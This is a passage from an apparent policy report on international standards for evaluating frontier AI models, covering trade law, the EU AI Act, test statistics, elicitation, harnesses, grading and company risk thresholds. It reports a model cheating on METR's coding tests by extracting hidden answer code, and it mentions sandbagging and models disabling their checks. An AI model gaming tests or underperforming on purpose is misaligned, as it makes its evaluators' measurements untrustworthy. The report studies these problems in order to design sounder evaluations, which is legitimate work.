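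By the same reasoning, a standard adopted by a narrow vote can still have legal effect. The sardine ruling applies only to the TBT Agreement, but the SPS Agreement likewise refers simply to standards that Codex has "established". The ractopamine limits, which passed by two votes, therefore seem to count as much as standards that nobody opposed. An AI body could in principle outvote its most reluctant members and still produce a benchmark for trade law. Doing this often would be risky, because the outvoted members might be the states where the developers are based.

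### Who must be allowed to join

The TBT Agreement names no equivalent of Codex, so a government that wants the presumption has to show that a suitable international body wrote the standard. *International Food Standards under WTO Law* (de Amstalden, 2014) notes that the meaning of "international standard" became disputed because so much depends on it.

In 2000 the WTO committee that oversees the treaty agreed on six principles for developing international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the needs of developing countries. Effectiveness includes keeping up with scientific and technical change. Some regional trade agreements also commit their parties to follow the principles, which strengthens them between those countries.

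In the dispute known as US–Tuna II, Mexico objected to American rules on labelling tuna as "dolphin-safe" and wanted the United States to use a definition developed under a regional agreement on dolphin conservation. New countries could join that agreement only if the existing parties decided by consensus to invite them. Mexico called the invitation a formality. In *United States – Measures concerning the importation, marketing and sale of tuna and tuna products* (2012), the WTO's Appellate Body found that the agreement was not open to all WTO members. Its definition therefore did not qualify as an international standard, and the United States had no duty under Article 2.4 to use it.

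An invitation-only group of AI testing institutes would probably fail for the same reason, however good its tests were. Suppose ten governments wrote a test for dangerous cyber capabilities and one of them required every imported model to take it. Using the group's test would not in itself break trade law, but the importing government would have to defend the requirement without the presumption, by showing that it did not discriminate or restrict trade more than necessary. Governments outside the group would have no duty to use the test in their own rules.

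The openness condition concerns whether states may join, so a body remains open even if some choose to stay out. If the United States or China declined to join an AI body that would have admitted it, the body's standards could still qualify, and both countries would still have obligations under the TBT Agreement. The body would not be open if its founders excluded a rival to protect secrets or speed up their work. The work itself must also be open, so a body could not admit everyone and then reserve the drafting for a few members.

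Read literally, the condition that a body be open to all WTO members could cause difficulties even for a United Nations body. Taiwan, which makes many of the world's most advanced chips, belongs to the WTO but not the UN, so a body that admitted only UN members would exclude it. The SPS Agreement avoids this kind of argument by naming Codex and the IPPC directly.

A small group could get around the problem by developing a test quickly and then offering it to an open standards organisation. For the process to be open in practice, the organisation would have to let its other members change the text. This would probably sacrifice some of the speed that made the small group attractive.

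### Whether a model is a product

The TBT Agreement covers goods but not services, according to the WTO guide, and it is not clear which a frontier model is. A robot or medical device with a model inside it is a good, and a model sold on a disk arguably is too. But most customers of the leading developers never receive the model. They send requests over the internet to the developer's computers and receive answers, which looks much more like buying a service.

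WTO members have disagreed since the late 1990s about how to classify software and other digital content delivered over a network. The EU has favoured treating electronic deliveries as services, while the United States has been more open to applying the rules for goods. Supporters of the goods approach can argue that a program that counts as a good when sold on a disc should still count as one when it is downloaded. That argument works better for a model whose parameters a customer downloads than for one that stays on the developer's computers. The same model could therefore come under different rules depending on how its developer sells it.

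If a model counts as a service, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applies, and international standards have a smaller role. In sectors that a country has agreed to open to foreign suppliers, adjudicators take account of any international standards the country applies when they judge certain complaints about its licensing and technical rules. GATS has no general duty like that in Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. Both treaties require a relevant standards organisation to be open to bodies from all WTO members, so an invitation-only AI body would have difficulty under either.

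Even for goods, the TBT Agreement's coverage would depend on the details of an AI law. A rule that a model must refuse certain requests sets a product characteristic, and a test of whether it does so is a conformity assessment procedure. A duty to run a test and publish the score, without requiring a particular result, is harder to place in the agreement's categories. The agreement might therefore cover disclosure rules least, though governments would find them easiest to accept.

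States could avoid these difficulties by writing a new agreement that named an AI standards body and covered models however developers delivered them. Getting every WTO member to agree would be hard, but a smaller group could start. The TBT Agreement developed from a 1979 code that only some trading nations accepted, and it became binding on all WTO members in 1995.

### National security and the missing appeal

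The GATT, the main agreement on trade in goods, allows a country to take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations. The GATS, which covers trade in services, has a similar exception. The United States has long maintained that each country decides for itself when the exception applies, but WTO panels have disagreed. In a 2019 ruling on a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed, while leaving the country invoking the exception considerable freedom to choose its response.

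It is less certain how the GATT exception applies to obligations under the TBT Agreement. The TBT Agreement itself accepts national security as a reason for regulation and lets governments withhold information when they consider disclosure contrary to their essential security interests. A government could therefore refuse to reveal the questions in a test on biological weapons. It might also reject the international test and use a secret one of its own, and foreign developers would then be unable to prepare for the test or effectively challenge a bad result.

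Governments would rarely raise security claims in a dispute over sardines, but they would in disputes over frontier models, most often over tests for cyberattacks and weapons, where common standards might be most valuable. Trade law would probably have more influence over less sensitive tests, such as those for reliability or leaks of personal information.

Enforcement is also weaker than it was when the Appellate Body decided the three disputes described above. The United States blocked new appointments to the body, which lost the ability to hear appeals in December 2019. Panels can still hear complaints, but a losing country can keep a panel's findings from becoming binding by filing an appeal that no one is there to decide. Prévost links the breakdown partly to a view that WTO adjudicators had interfered too much in national policy.

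In 2020 the EU, China and some other WTO members set up an arbitration arrangement to replace appeals in disputes among themselves. The United States, which has the most prominent frontier developers, did not join, so a dispute between it and the EU could end without a binding result. The duties to notify rules and answer questions do not depend on an appeal court. Governments often follow rules that nobody is likely to enforce, particularly when they want others to do the same, but that is a weaker guarantee than the SPS Agreement offered in 1995.

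### Force from the EU's own law

The EU's AI Act shows how a single jurisdiction can give a voluntary standard legal force without the WTO. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the frontier models, to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". An evaluation standard could supply those protocols, and the Act, unlike trade law, requires developers to test.

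The Act gives its strongest support to harmonised standards, which the European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's official journal, a company that complies with the standard is presumed to conform with the legal obligations it covers. Article 3.2 of the SPS Agreement creates a similar presumption, but for governments rather than companies.

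The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard. Developers may rely on it as evidence of compliance only until a harmonised standard is available, and the Act doesn't grant them the same presumption of compliance. Signing still has a practical advantage, because the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. A developer that follows neither a code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025 but is still subject to the Act.

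The EU AI Act allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer could avoid the obligations by staying out of the European market, but it would lose its customers there. For a large company, running an agreed set of tests would probably cost much less than losing those customers.

An international test could gain this force if the European organisations adopted it as a harmonised standard, or if a later version of the Code referred to it. The EU would have a reason to accept an open international standard, because it could then claim the presumption in the TBT Agreement if another country complained. But the EU would keep control over the legal effect, since it could adopt only part of the test or change the Act under pressure from its own industry.

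### Buyers and insurers

Governments can also require tests when they buy AI systems. According to the WTO guide, the TBT Agreement does not cover the specifications public bodies write for their own purchases, and a separate agreement on public procurement binds only the members that signed it. A ministry buying an AI system could therefore demand results from a test even if most countries could not join the body that wrote it. If several large governments used the same contract terms, they could create a common standard without negotiating a treaty.

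Private buyers can also give a voluntary standard force. In other industries, companies use private standards to manage their suppliers or respond to consumers' concerns, and suppliers that don't meet them can be kept out of a market even though no law requires them. Developing countries have complained at the WTO that these standards are often stricter than regulations, multiply quickly, and are adopted without the public notice that governments must give. A bank or hospital group could ask every AI supplier for the same evaluation report. But if each buyer asked for a different report, developers would face the duplicate testing that a common standard is meant to prevent.

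An insurer could make a test a condition of cover or offer a lower premium to a developer that passed. Insurance works best when insurers can estimate future losses from many past ones. The most serious harms from frontier models are rare or have not happened yet, and they might cost more than any insurer could pay. Insurers therefore have a clearer reason to support tests for fraud or leaks of customer data than tests for help with biological weapons.

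The third premise is that some legal or commercial force will make states and developers use the standard. The WTO treaties provide only part of that force by giving governments that already regulate AI a reason to use an open international standard, and even that depends on unsettled questions about services and security. The AI Act is stronger where it applies because it requires developers to test, and public and private buyers can add pressure without a treaty. The premise has little support for states with no interest in testing, unless their developers want to sell abroad. Even then, the pressure applies mainly to models offered to others. A developer that keeps its most capable model for its own research does not have to satisfy an importing country or a customer who wants a certificate.

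## What a standard test of a frontier model has to specify

A law or contract can require a test only if someone has written down how to run it. Three recent documents partly do this for frontier models. The Network completed its guide for independent testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, AI 800-2, for comment in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The European Commission (2025) released a Code of Practice whose Safety and Security chapter covers model evaluations in Appendix 3.

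The Network and NIST give testers voluntary advice, in the order they would need it. Appendix 3 describes the quality of testing that developers who have signed the Code must achieve, and leaves most of the method to them. The Network's guide builds on the NIST draft, so the two agree on a good deal. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) reports that an earlier list of practices from the Network also reflected much of the American institute's own work. Agreement between the guide and the draft is therefore weaker evidence of an international consensus than agreement between two independent texts would be, although eight other countries and the EU also belong to the Network.

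### The objective and the construct

The Network tells evaluators to settle a test's purpose first, because comparing several models takes a different test from finding out whether a single model could help criminals break into computers. In advice summarised by the AI Security Institute, France's institute adds that evaluators should know which decision the test will inform, who will make it, and which results would change it. The EU Code sets much of the purpose itself by requiring every signatory to examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Network leaves the choice of risk to each tester. An international body that wanted comparable results would have to choose for everyone.

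The construct is the exact ability a test tries to measure. The Network asks for a definition precise enough to apply, a note of what the definition excludes, and separate measurements of any component skills. A test has construct validity if it measures that ability and not something similar. The two are easy to confuse. NIST gives the example of people who claim that an AI system can reason mathematically when the benchmark measured only how accurately it answered mathematics problems.

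The gap between what a test measures and what a model can do can be wider for dangerous abilities. A multiple-choice virology test measures what a model knows. Governments are more worried that the model could guide an untrained person through laboratory work, which also depends on diagnosing failed experiments and explaining things to a beginner. A high score would be a reason to investigate further, but it wouldn't show that the model could provide that guidance.

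Automated grading can make the problem worse. The Network warns that it pushes testers towards abilities that machines can score easily, and wants them to choose automation deliberately. A standards body would face the same pressure, since easily scored tests are the easiest to agree on.

Appendix 3 uses slightly different terms, requiring internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, these mean that the test's procedure supports its conclusion, that the result holds outside the test, and that others can get the same result. The appendix does not name construct validity, but a test that measured the wrong ability would have little external validity. Both documents require each tester to argue that its test is valid. With a shared standard, the body would make that argument once, before adopting the test, when its members could challenge it.

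### How many tasks

Most independent testers will start from existing benchmarks. The Network advises them to read some of the tasks themselves and to check that the difficulty suits the models. A benchmark is saturated when strong models all score too highly for it to distinguish them. The tasks should also vary, because a flaw shared by all of them would affect every result. The Network recommends a power analysis to calculate how many tasks a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. Neither the Network nor Appendix 3 sets a minimum number of tasks.

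The number matters because any set of tasks is only a sample of those that the tester could have chosen. Suppose a model attempts 200 tasks once each and solves 60, a score of 30%. Each task counts as 1 if the model solves it and 0 if it fails. If the chance of success is p, the variance of one such result is p − p², or p(1 − p). The variance of the average over n independent tasks is p(1 − p) ÷ n, and the standard error is the square root of that:

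√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points.

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score. Here that is 6.4 points, so the interval runs from 23.6% to 36.4%. If the tester used four times as many tasks and the model again solved 30%, the standard error would halve to 1.6 points and the interval would run from 26.8% to 33.2%. Narrowing the interval to one point on each side would take about 8,000 tasks, more than anyone could write for a long cyberattack exercise.

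The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 200 tasks were 20 problems in ten versions each, and the model always solved either all the versions of a problem or none, the test would contain only 20 independent results, and the standard error would be about 10 points. Repeated attempts at the same tasks reduce the uncertainty that comes from a model answering differently each time, but they do not make up for an unrepresentative choice of tasks. A standard therefore has to specify the number of tasks and the number of attempts separately.

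It should also name the formula used to calculate uncertainty. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI institute on the website of the industry department (ISED), gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89% for a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The simple formula above would give about 76% to 90%. The difference is small there but serious near zero, where the results of many tests of dangerous abilities fall. If a model fails all ten attempts at an attack, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the tester were certain. But a model that succeeded a quarter of the time would still fail all ten attempts in about one series out of 18.

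Testers comparing two models must also choose whether to compare total scores or results on each task. Suppose a second model solves 72 of the same 200 tasks, which puts it six points ahead. If the tester treats the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the gap is 4.7 points, and chance could easily explain it. But tasks that both models solved, or both failed, give no information about which is better. If the second model solved 16 tasks that the first failed, and the first solved only 4 that the second failed, the standard error falls to 2.2 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation. ISED cautions readers against seeing a difference between models whose intervals overlap. That is sensible when only the totals are available, but a standard could allow a better comparison by requiring results for each task.

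In a companion report, AI 800-3, NIST applied a family of more elaborate statistical models to the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and found that these methods often measured uncertainty more precisely than current ones. An international standard would not need to require them from the start, as long as it required testers to keep the results for each task so that someone could apply them later.

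### Contamination

Language models learn from large collections of text, much of it from the internet. If those collections include a test's questions and answers, a model can score well by remembering them. This is called contamination, and the confidence interval does not account for it. Suppose 20 of the 200 tasks had leaked and the model solved them all from memory, while solving 30% of the other 180. Its score would be 37%, above the top of the interval calculated earlier. Adding more tasks would not help if the same share of them had leaked, because the interval would narrow around the same inflated score.

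Testers usually protect a test by keeping some or all of it secret. The Network suggests keeping the questions, the answers or both private. ISED argues that testers have to withhold a large part of a test, since developers can use the published part to generate similar training material. It also proposes comparing a model's scores on the published and withheld parts, which can show whether the model has seen the published questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes an American programme that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that process images as well as text.

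Appendix 3 does not mention contamination by name, but the Code bars developers from storing or analysing exchanges between the model and an outside evaluator during a test without the evaluator's express permission. A separate clause, on monitoring models after release, forbids training on such material without permission. These rules protect new private tests but not questions that are already public.

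Secrecy is awkward for a body built like Codex, whose methods of analysis any food laboratory can read and follow. An AI body could publish the procedure, the scoring rules and some sample tasks, and have trusted institutes keep the actual test tasks secret. ISED thinks the Network's institutes are well suited to this role. But a country without such an institute would have to accept results from tasks it had never seen, perhaps on the word of the developer's own government.

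### Elicitation

A model may do badly on a test because the prompt is confusing, or because it refuses or stops reasoning too early. The Network treats elicitation, which removes such obstacles, as an experiment. The tester changes a prompt or setting, records what changed and why, and looks at the effect on the score. NIST calls much the same process "performance optimisation".

A tester who adjusts prompts on the tasks used for the final score is likely to overestimate the model, because some adjustments will happen to suit those particular tasks. The Network therefore recommends dividing the tasks into three separate groups: two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. It calls failing to separate tuning and final data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

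This makes a test more expensive, because only 40 to 60 of 200 tasks would count towards the final score. If a model scored 30% on 50 tasks, the standard error would be 6.5 points and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 17% to 43%. A body that wanted 200 tasks in the final group would need 800 in total if it reserved a quarter of them. The Network says that its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that a tester with a very large set can tune on a smaller share.

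The tester also has to record the settings, including how much randomness the model uses in choosing its words, how much reasoning it does before answering, which company's servers it runs on, and whether its safeguards are switched on. The servers matter because some providers run compressed versions of a model or limit how much text it can take in. If a standard named only the model, all of these settings could vary between tests.

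Appendix 3 instead specifies how good the elicitation must be. It has to be at least state of the art and match the skill of people who might misuse the model in the scenario being examined. It must also match how customers are likely to use the model, including the tools they will connect. The European Commission's text lists fine-tuning (further training) among the possible techniques, whereas the Network concentrates on prompts and settings. The Code also tells developers to reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

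A requirement to use the state of the art does not need to be amended when new techniques appear. But two competent testers may disagree about what the state of the art is, and someone also has to estimate how skilled the attackers are. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' reports with the Code's requirement. Such comparisons depend on the developers having described their elicitation.

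Good elicitation also needs time and access. Appendix 3 gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most risks and methods, and requires access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's written reasoning. A team with three days and only the public version could follow the Network's instructions and still get a lower score for the model, so a shared standard would need to set minimum time and access for testers as well as instructions.

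### The harness and the computing budget

The choice of harness can matter more than the choice of model. ARC Prize, a foundation that sets puzzle tests for AI, runs a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3 in which a model plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. In September 2026 the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, a new model from the American company OpenAI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

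The lower score came from the foundation's Standard harness, which presents the same simple interface to every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness used features OpenAI had designed for its own models. These preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations instead of losing their content.

The two best scores also came from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. The amount of reasoning therefore greatly affected the score in the Standard harness but barely changed it in the Provider Adapter. A testing standard that fixed the reasoning setting but not the harness would still have allowed very different scores for the same model.

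Readers soon lost track of the distinction. According to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by the technology news site TNW, a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with 62.7%. TNW had published the mismatched figures itself. Astra was still far ahead, but much of the apparent improvement came from the harness.

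The computing budget needs a similar rule, since a larger budget can raise a score, as the AI Security Institute expected in its simulated network. A standard could limit tokens, money or time, and each would favour different models. Astra's higher score on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $19,000 and its lower score about $26,000, so a dollar limit would not necessarily have reduced the higher score. The Network asks testers to balance thoroughness against cost, but leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice.

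### Fixed conditions or the best result

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. Preserving the reasoning and summarising long records raised the model's score on the benchmark's public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI recommends comparing models using tests with these settings, which match its own products. It had an obvious interest in a higher score, though ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with its finding.

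Tests under fixed conditions are cheap and easy to repeat, and they give developers fewer chances to tilt the results. They suit a buyer choosing between models or a regulator tracking progress over several years. But no interface is neutral, and a harness that discards a model's reasoning most disadvantages models trained to rely on it. ISED also warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage developers to game the test.

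The case for tailored elicitation is stronger when the ability being tested is dangerous. If a model completes an attack in a crude harness, testers know it can. If it fails, either the model or the harness could be at fault, so the result is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to help the model succeed. A company advertising its model wants the highest score it can get, but one that has to show its model is harmless benefits from poor elicitation. Appendix 3's requirement to match the skill of likely attackers is a sensible response to this.

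Tailoring has no clear stopping point, because a good team might find a better prompt with another month of work. Its score is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do, and two honest institutes could easily publish different scores for the same model. A standard could narrow the difference by giving every team the same tuning tasks, tools, token budget and number of days. Each team would choose its own prompts and report its best result within those limits.

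Each team could also run the model in a common harness, so that readers would have a comparable score as well as the best one. ARC Prize now intends to publish results from both of its harnesses, clearly labeled. Running both would be expensive for a long cyberattack test, and institutes with better engineers would still get more out of a model. But reporting two scores would be better than using one for both purposes, and governments would have to agree only on a procedure and a budget, not on a perfect harness.

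### Grading

Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, but longer answers are harder because there are many ways to be right. Testers often have another language model grade longer answers against a rubric, a written list of what an answer must contain. The Network asks evaluators to score consistently and to check the grading model's decisions against human graders' decisions on a representative sample.

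It does not specify how closely the two must agree, and the effect of grading errors depends on how many tasks the model solves. Suppose the grader wrongly fails 10% of good answers and wrongly passes 5% of bad ones. A model that solved 60 of 200 tasks would lose 6 and gain 7, so its score would hardly change. One that solved only 10 would lose 1 and gain 9 or 10, which would nearly double its score. A grader that works well for strong models can therefore make a weak one look much more capable than it is. A standard could set a maximum rate for each kind of error and require the grader to be checked on models of several ability levels.

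The rule for combining repeated attempts can affect a model's score more than the grader does. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, its average score will be about 30%. Under the pass@5 rule, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, the same model would score about 83%. If at least three of the five had to succeed, it would score about 16%. Pass@5 makes sense for a hacker who can keep trying, while a stricter rule suits a hospital that needs the right answer every time. The Network tells testers to choose the rule that fits the ability they are testing and to document it. Appendix 3 has no rule on this, though the Code requires developers to report how they scored each evaluation.

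### Debugging and the scoring of cheats

The Network recommends that, before a full test, testers run small trials and read the transcripts, especially those of failed or strange attempts. A model may have misread an instruction or formatted its answer so that the scoring program couldn't recognise it. A server may have been running a faulty version. If a trial score differs greatly from published ones, the tester should find out why before going on.

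Testers also look for cheating. A model may find the answers in a file left in the test environment, or disable the check that would have marked it wrong. The Network recommends cutting off internet access where the task does not need it, isolating the environment, and using another model to scan transcripts for cheating. It gives no rule for scoring attempts in which the model cheated.

The result of one evaluation in June 2026 depended almost entirely on that rule. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often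 than any other public model it had tested in the same kind of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

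Each rule has a drawback. Counting a cheat as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out removed all the data for several long tasks, which provide most of the information about a model this capable. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It based its judgment that the model was not far beyond its rivals partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other scores that OpenAI had shared.

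That judgement was reasonable for an expert group, but it would be a poor basis for a certificate. A standard could choose one rule for the main score and also require the results under the other rules, so that readers could see how much the choice mattered. It could also require testers to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks, though this takes time and the model may find another loophole. The standard also needs to specify the exact wording of the model's instructions, because METR thinks it can affect how often a model cheats.

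### Reporting

The three documents differ most on reporting. The Network's guide has no section on it and excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. Its part on debugging advises testers to give confidence intervals or standard errors. The guide is more thorough about records, and tells testers to keep full transcripts along with the model version, provider, test code and every setting. NIST's draft devotes one of its three parts to analysing and reporting results.

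The European Commission's text of the Code requires the developer to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report must describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation for each relevant evaluation, compare the results with human performance where that applies, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection stops the developer from showing only flattering examples, but five samples are too few to estimate how often the model behaves in a given way. The details required for each evaluation do not include confidence intervals, so a developer could apparently report a score of 30% on 200 tasks without stating how uncertain it was.

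ISED would have every evaluator state the test's purpose, method, model settings, limitations and any conflict of interest. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows why disclosing conflicts of interest matters. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions in response to the review, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information, according to METR. METR also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

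Public reports should leave out some details, because a complete account of a successful attack on a model's safeguards would show others how to repeat it. ISED proposes releasing more to governments and other trusted institutions than to the public, and giving developers the detail they need to fix a weakness. An international standard would have to define who counts as trusted, which is both a political and a technical decision.

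### What the Network's guide leaves out

The Network limited its first guide to existing automated tests, mostly of capability. This was a practical place to begin, but it excludes many of the methods that governments would want for testing the most dangerous abilities. The EU Code calls for several of these methods but usually doesn't specify how to carry them out.

| Outside the Network's guide | What it involves | Treatment in the EU Code |
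|---|---|---|
| Agent tests | Long tasks in which a model uses tools and chooses its own steps | Elicitation must match the tools and software that users are expected to have |
| Safeguard tests | Attempts to get round a model's protections | Required, including under deliberate attack |
| Propensity tests | How likely a model is to behave in a certain way | Required where relevant to the risk |
| Human uplift studies | Whether people do a task better with the model than without it | Named as one possible method |
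| Expert capability assessment | Whether a model can do specialised work at a professional level | Not named, but testing teams need expertise in the subject |
| Open-world tests | Open-ended work in realistic settings | Open-ended testing required, in broader terms |
| Building new tests | Writing the tasks and scoring rules | Testers must have time to design them |
| Interpreting results | What a score says about the world | Developers must justify their conclusions about risk |

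METR's coding tasks and ARC Prize's games are both agent tests, so they fall outside the guide, although the Network thinks many of the guide's practices apply to agents too. The Network's members plan to focus on agents next. NIST's draft already covers agent systems, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a further NIST draft for organisations that want to build their own evaluations. Standardising agent tests should be possible, since a document can specify a harness, a budget and a rule on cheating, even if it has to be long.

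Human uplift studies would be harder to share. They compare people who use the model with people who have only ordinary help, such as an internet search. Biology students in one country and untrained volunteers in another could get very different results from the same model, even if the testers in both countries followed the same instructions. A standard would have to specify the participants' education, the time they have and the help available to the comparison group. Testers would also need to recruit new people for each important model.

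## The difference between a test method and a limit on risk

A test method is a procedure for measuring something, while a limit sets how much of it is acceptable, or what must happen when a measurement passes a certain point. Codex publishes both. Its limit for ractopamine in muscle is 10 micrograms per kilogram. A laboratory method for the same drug would specify how to sample the meat, how to extract the drug and which instrument to use. If the laboratory finds 8 micrograms per kilogram, that result is equally valid in a country that allows 10 and in one that allows none.

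In AI, a method for measuring cyber capability would specify the simulated network, the harness, the token budget and the scoring rule. A limit, which developers call a threshold, would be the capability level at which a developer may not release the model without stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets a threshold called High for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can automate either whole cyber operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of important vulnerabilities. OpenAI then requires strong safeguards before release. The threshold doesn't include a test method, so two companies could adopt the same wording and measure capability differently.

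### A limit of 35%

Suppose a state forbids the release of any model that can complete more than 35% of the tasks in a cyber test. A model solves 60 of 200 tasks, a score of 30%, with a 95% interval from 23.6% to 36.4%. Even if all regulators accept this measurement, they could still disagree about whether to allow the model's release.

A regulator who looked only at the score would allow the release. A cautious one might require the whole interval to lie below the limit, and would block the model because the interval's upper end, 36.4%, is above it. A lenient one might block a model only if its whole interval lay above the limit. With 200 tasks and the same legal limit of 35%, the cautious regulator would allow no score above 28.5%, while the lenient one would block no score below 42%.

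The cautious regulator's decision also depends on the confidence level. The model would still fail with a 90% interval, which runs from 24.7% to 35.3%, but it would pass with an 80% interval, which ends at 34.2%. The developer could also pay for a longer test. If the model again scored 30% on about 325 tasks, the upper end of the 95% interval would fall just below 35%.

Choosing between these rules means deciding whether it is worse to block a harmless model or to release a dangerous one. A test method can require testers to report an interval, but the rule for acting on that interval should be part of the limit on risk.

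OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian law, says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI did this publicly in August 2026, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the level above High.

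Official laboratories in the EU usually allow for measurement uncertainty before they report a pesticide residue as over the limit, so a sample that reads slightly above the limit may pass. This is reasonable for residues because experts normally set the acceptable daily intake well below the highest dose that caused no harm in animal studies. An AI threshold has no such safety margin unless someone deliberately adds one.

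### Three companies' limits on biological risk

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for help with biological weapons. The table draws on OpenAI's policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the company plans to do |
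|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help people with a basic technical background create known biological or chemical threats | Apply strong security, and safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly help people with, for example, a science degree make or obtain and deploy weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Maintain or improve existing protections, including filters and access controls |
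| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Apply security and deployment safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human help | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | Extend existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers |

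The three companies' thresholds for less skilled attackers look similar, and one human uplift study of science graduates could inform all of them. But the companies use different baselines. OpenAI's High threshold is measured against unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind's against no generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If participants completed 30% of the steps with a new model, 25% with a 2023 model and 10% with an internet search, the new model's contribution would be 5 percentage points compared with the 2023 model, or 20 compared with the internet search.

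The companies would also respond differently to the same result. Suppose a test showed that a well-funded team of recent PhDs could use a model to design and spread a new pathogen as harmful as COVID-19, without recruiting a leading specialist. The model would probably cross both OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. OpenAI's policy would require the company to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic would extend its existing protections to more uses and recommend ways for governments to detect and respond to the threat.

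Anthropic recommends more than this for the industry, including protections that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard alone. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the company's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that it says so publicly, keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Both companies' limits therefore depend partly on what their competitors do.

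The limits also change often. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its own policy in August 2026.

### From a score to a decision

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests. These are scores chosen in advance that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then considers the model's results alongside other evidence, such as experts' attempts to use the model for an attack.

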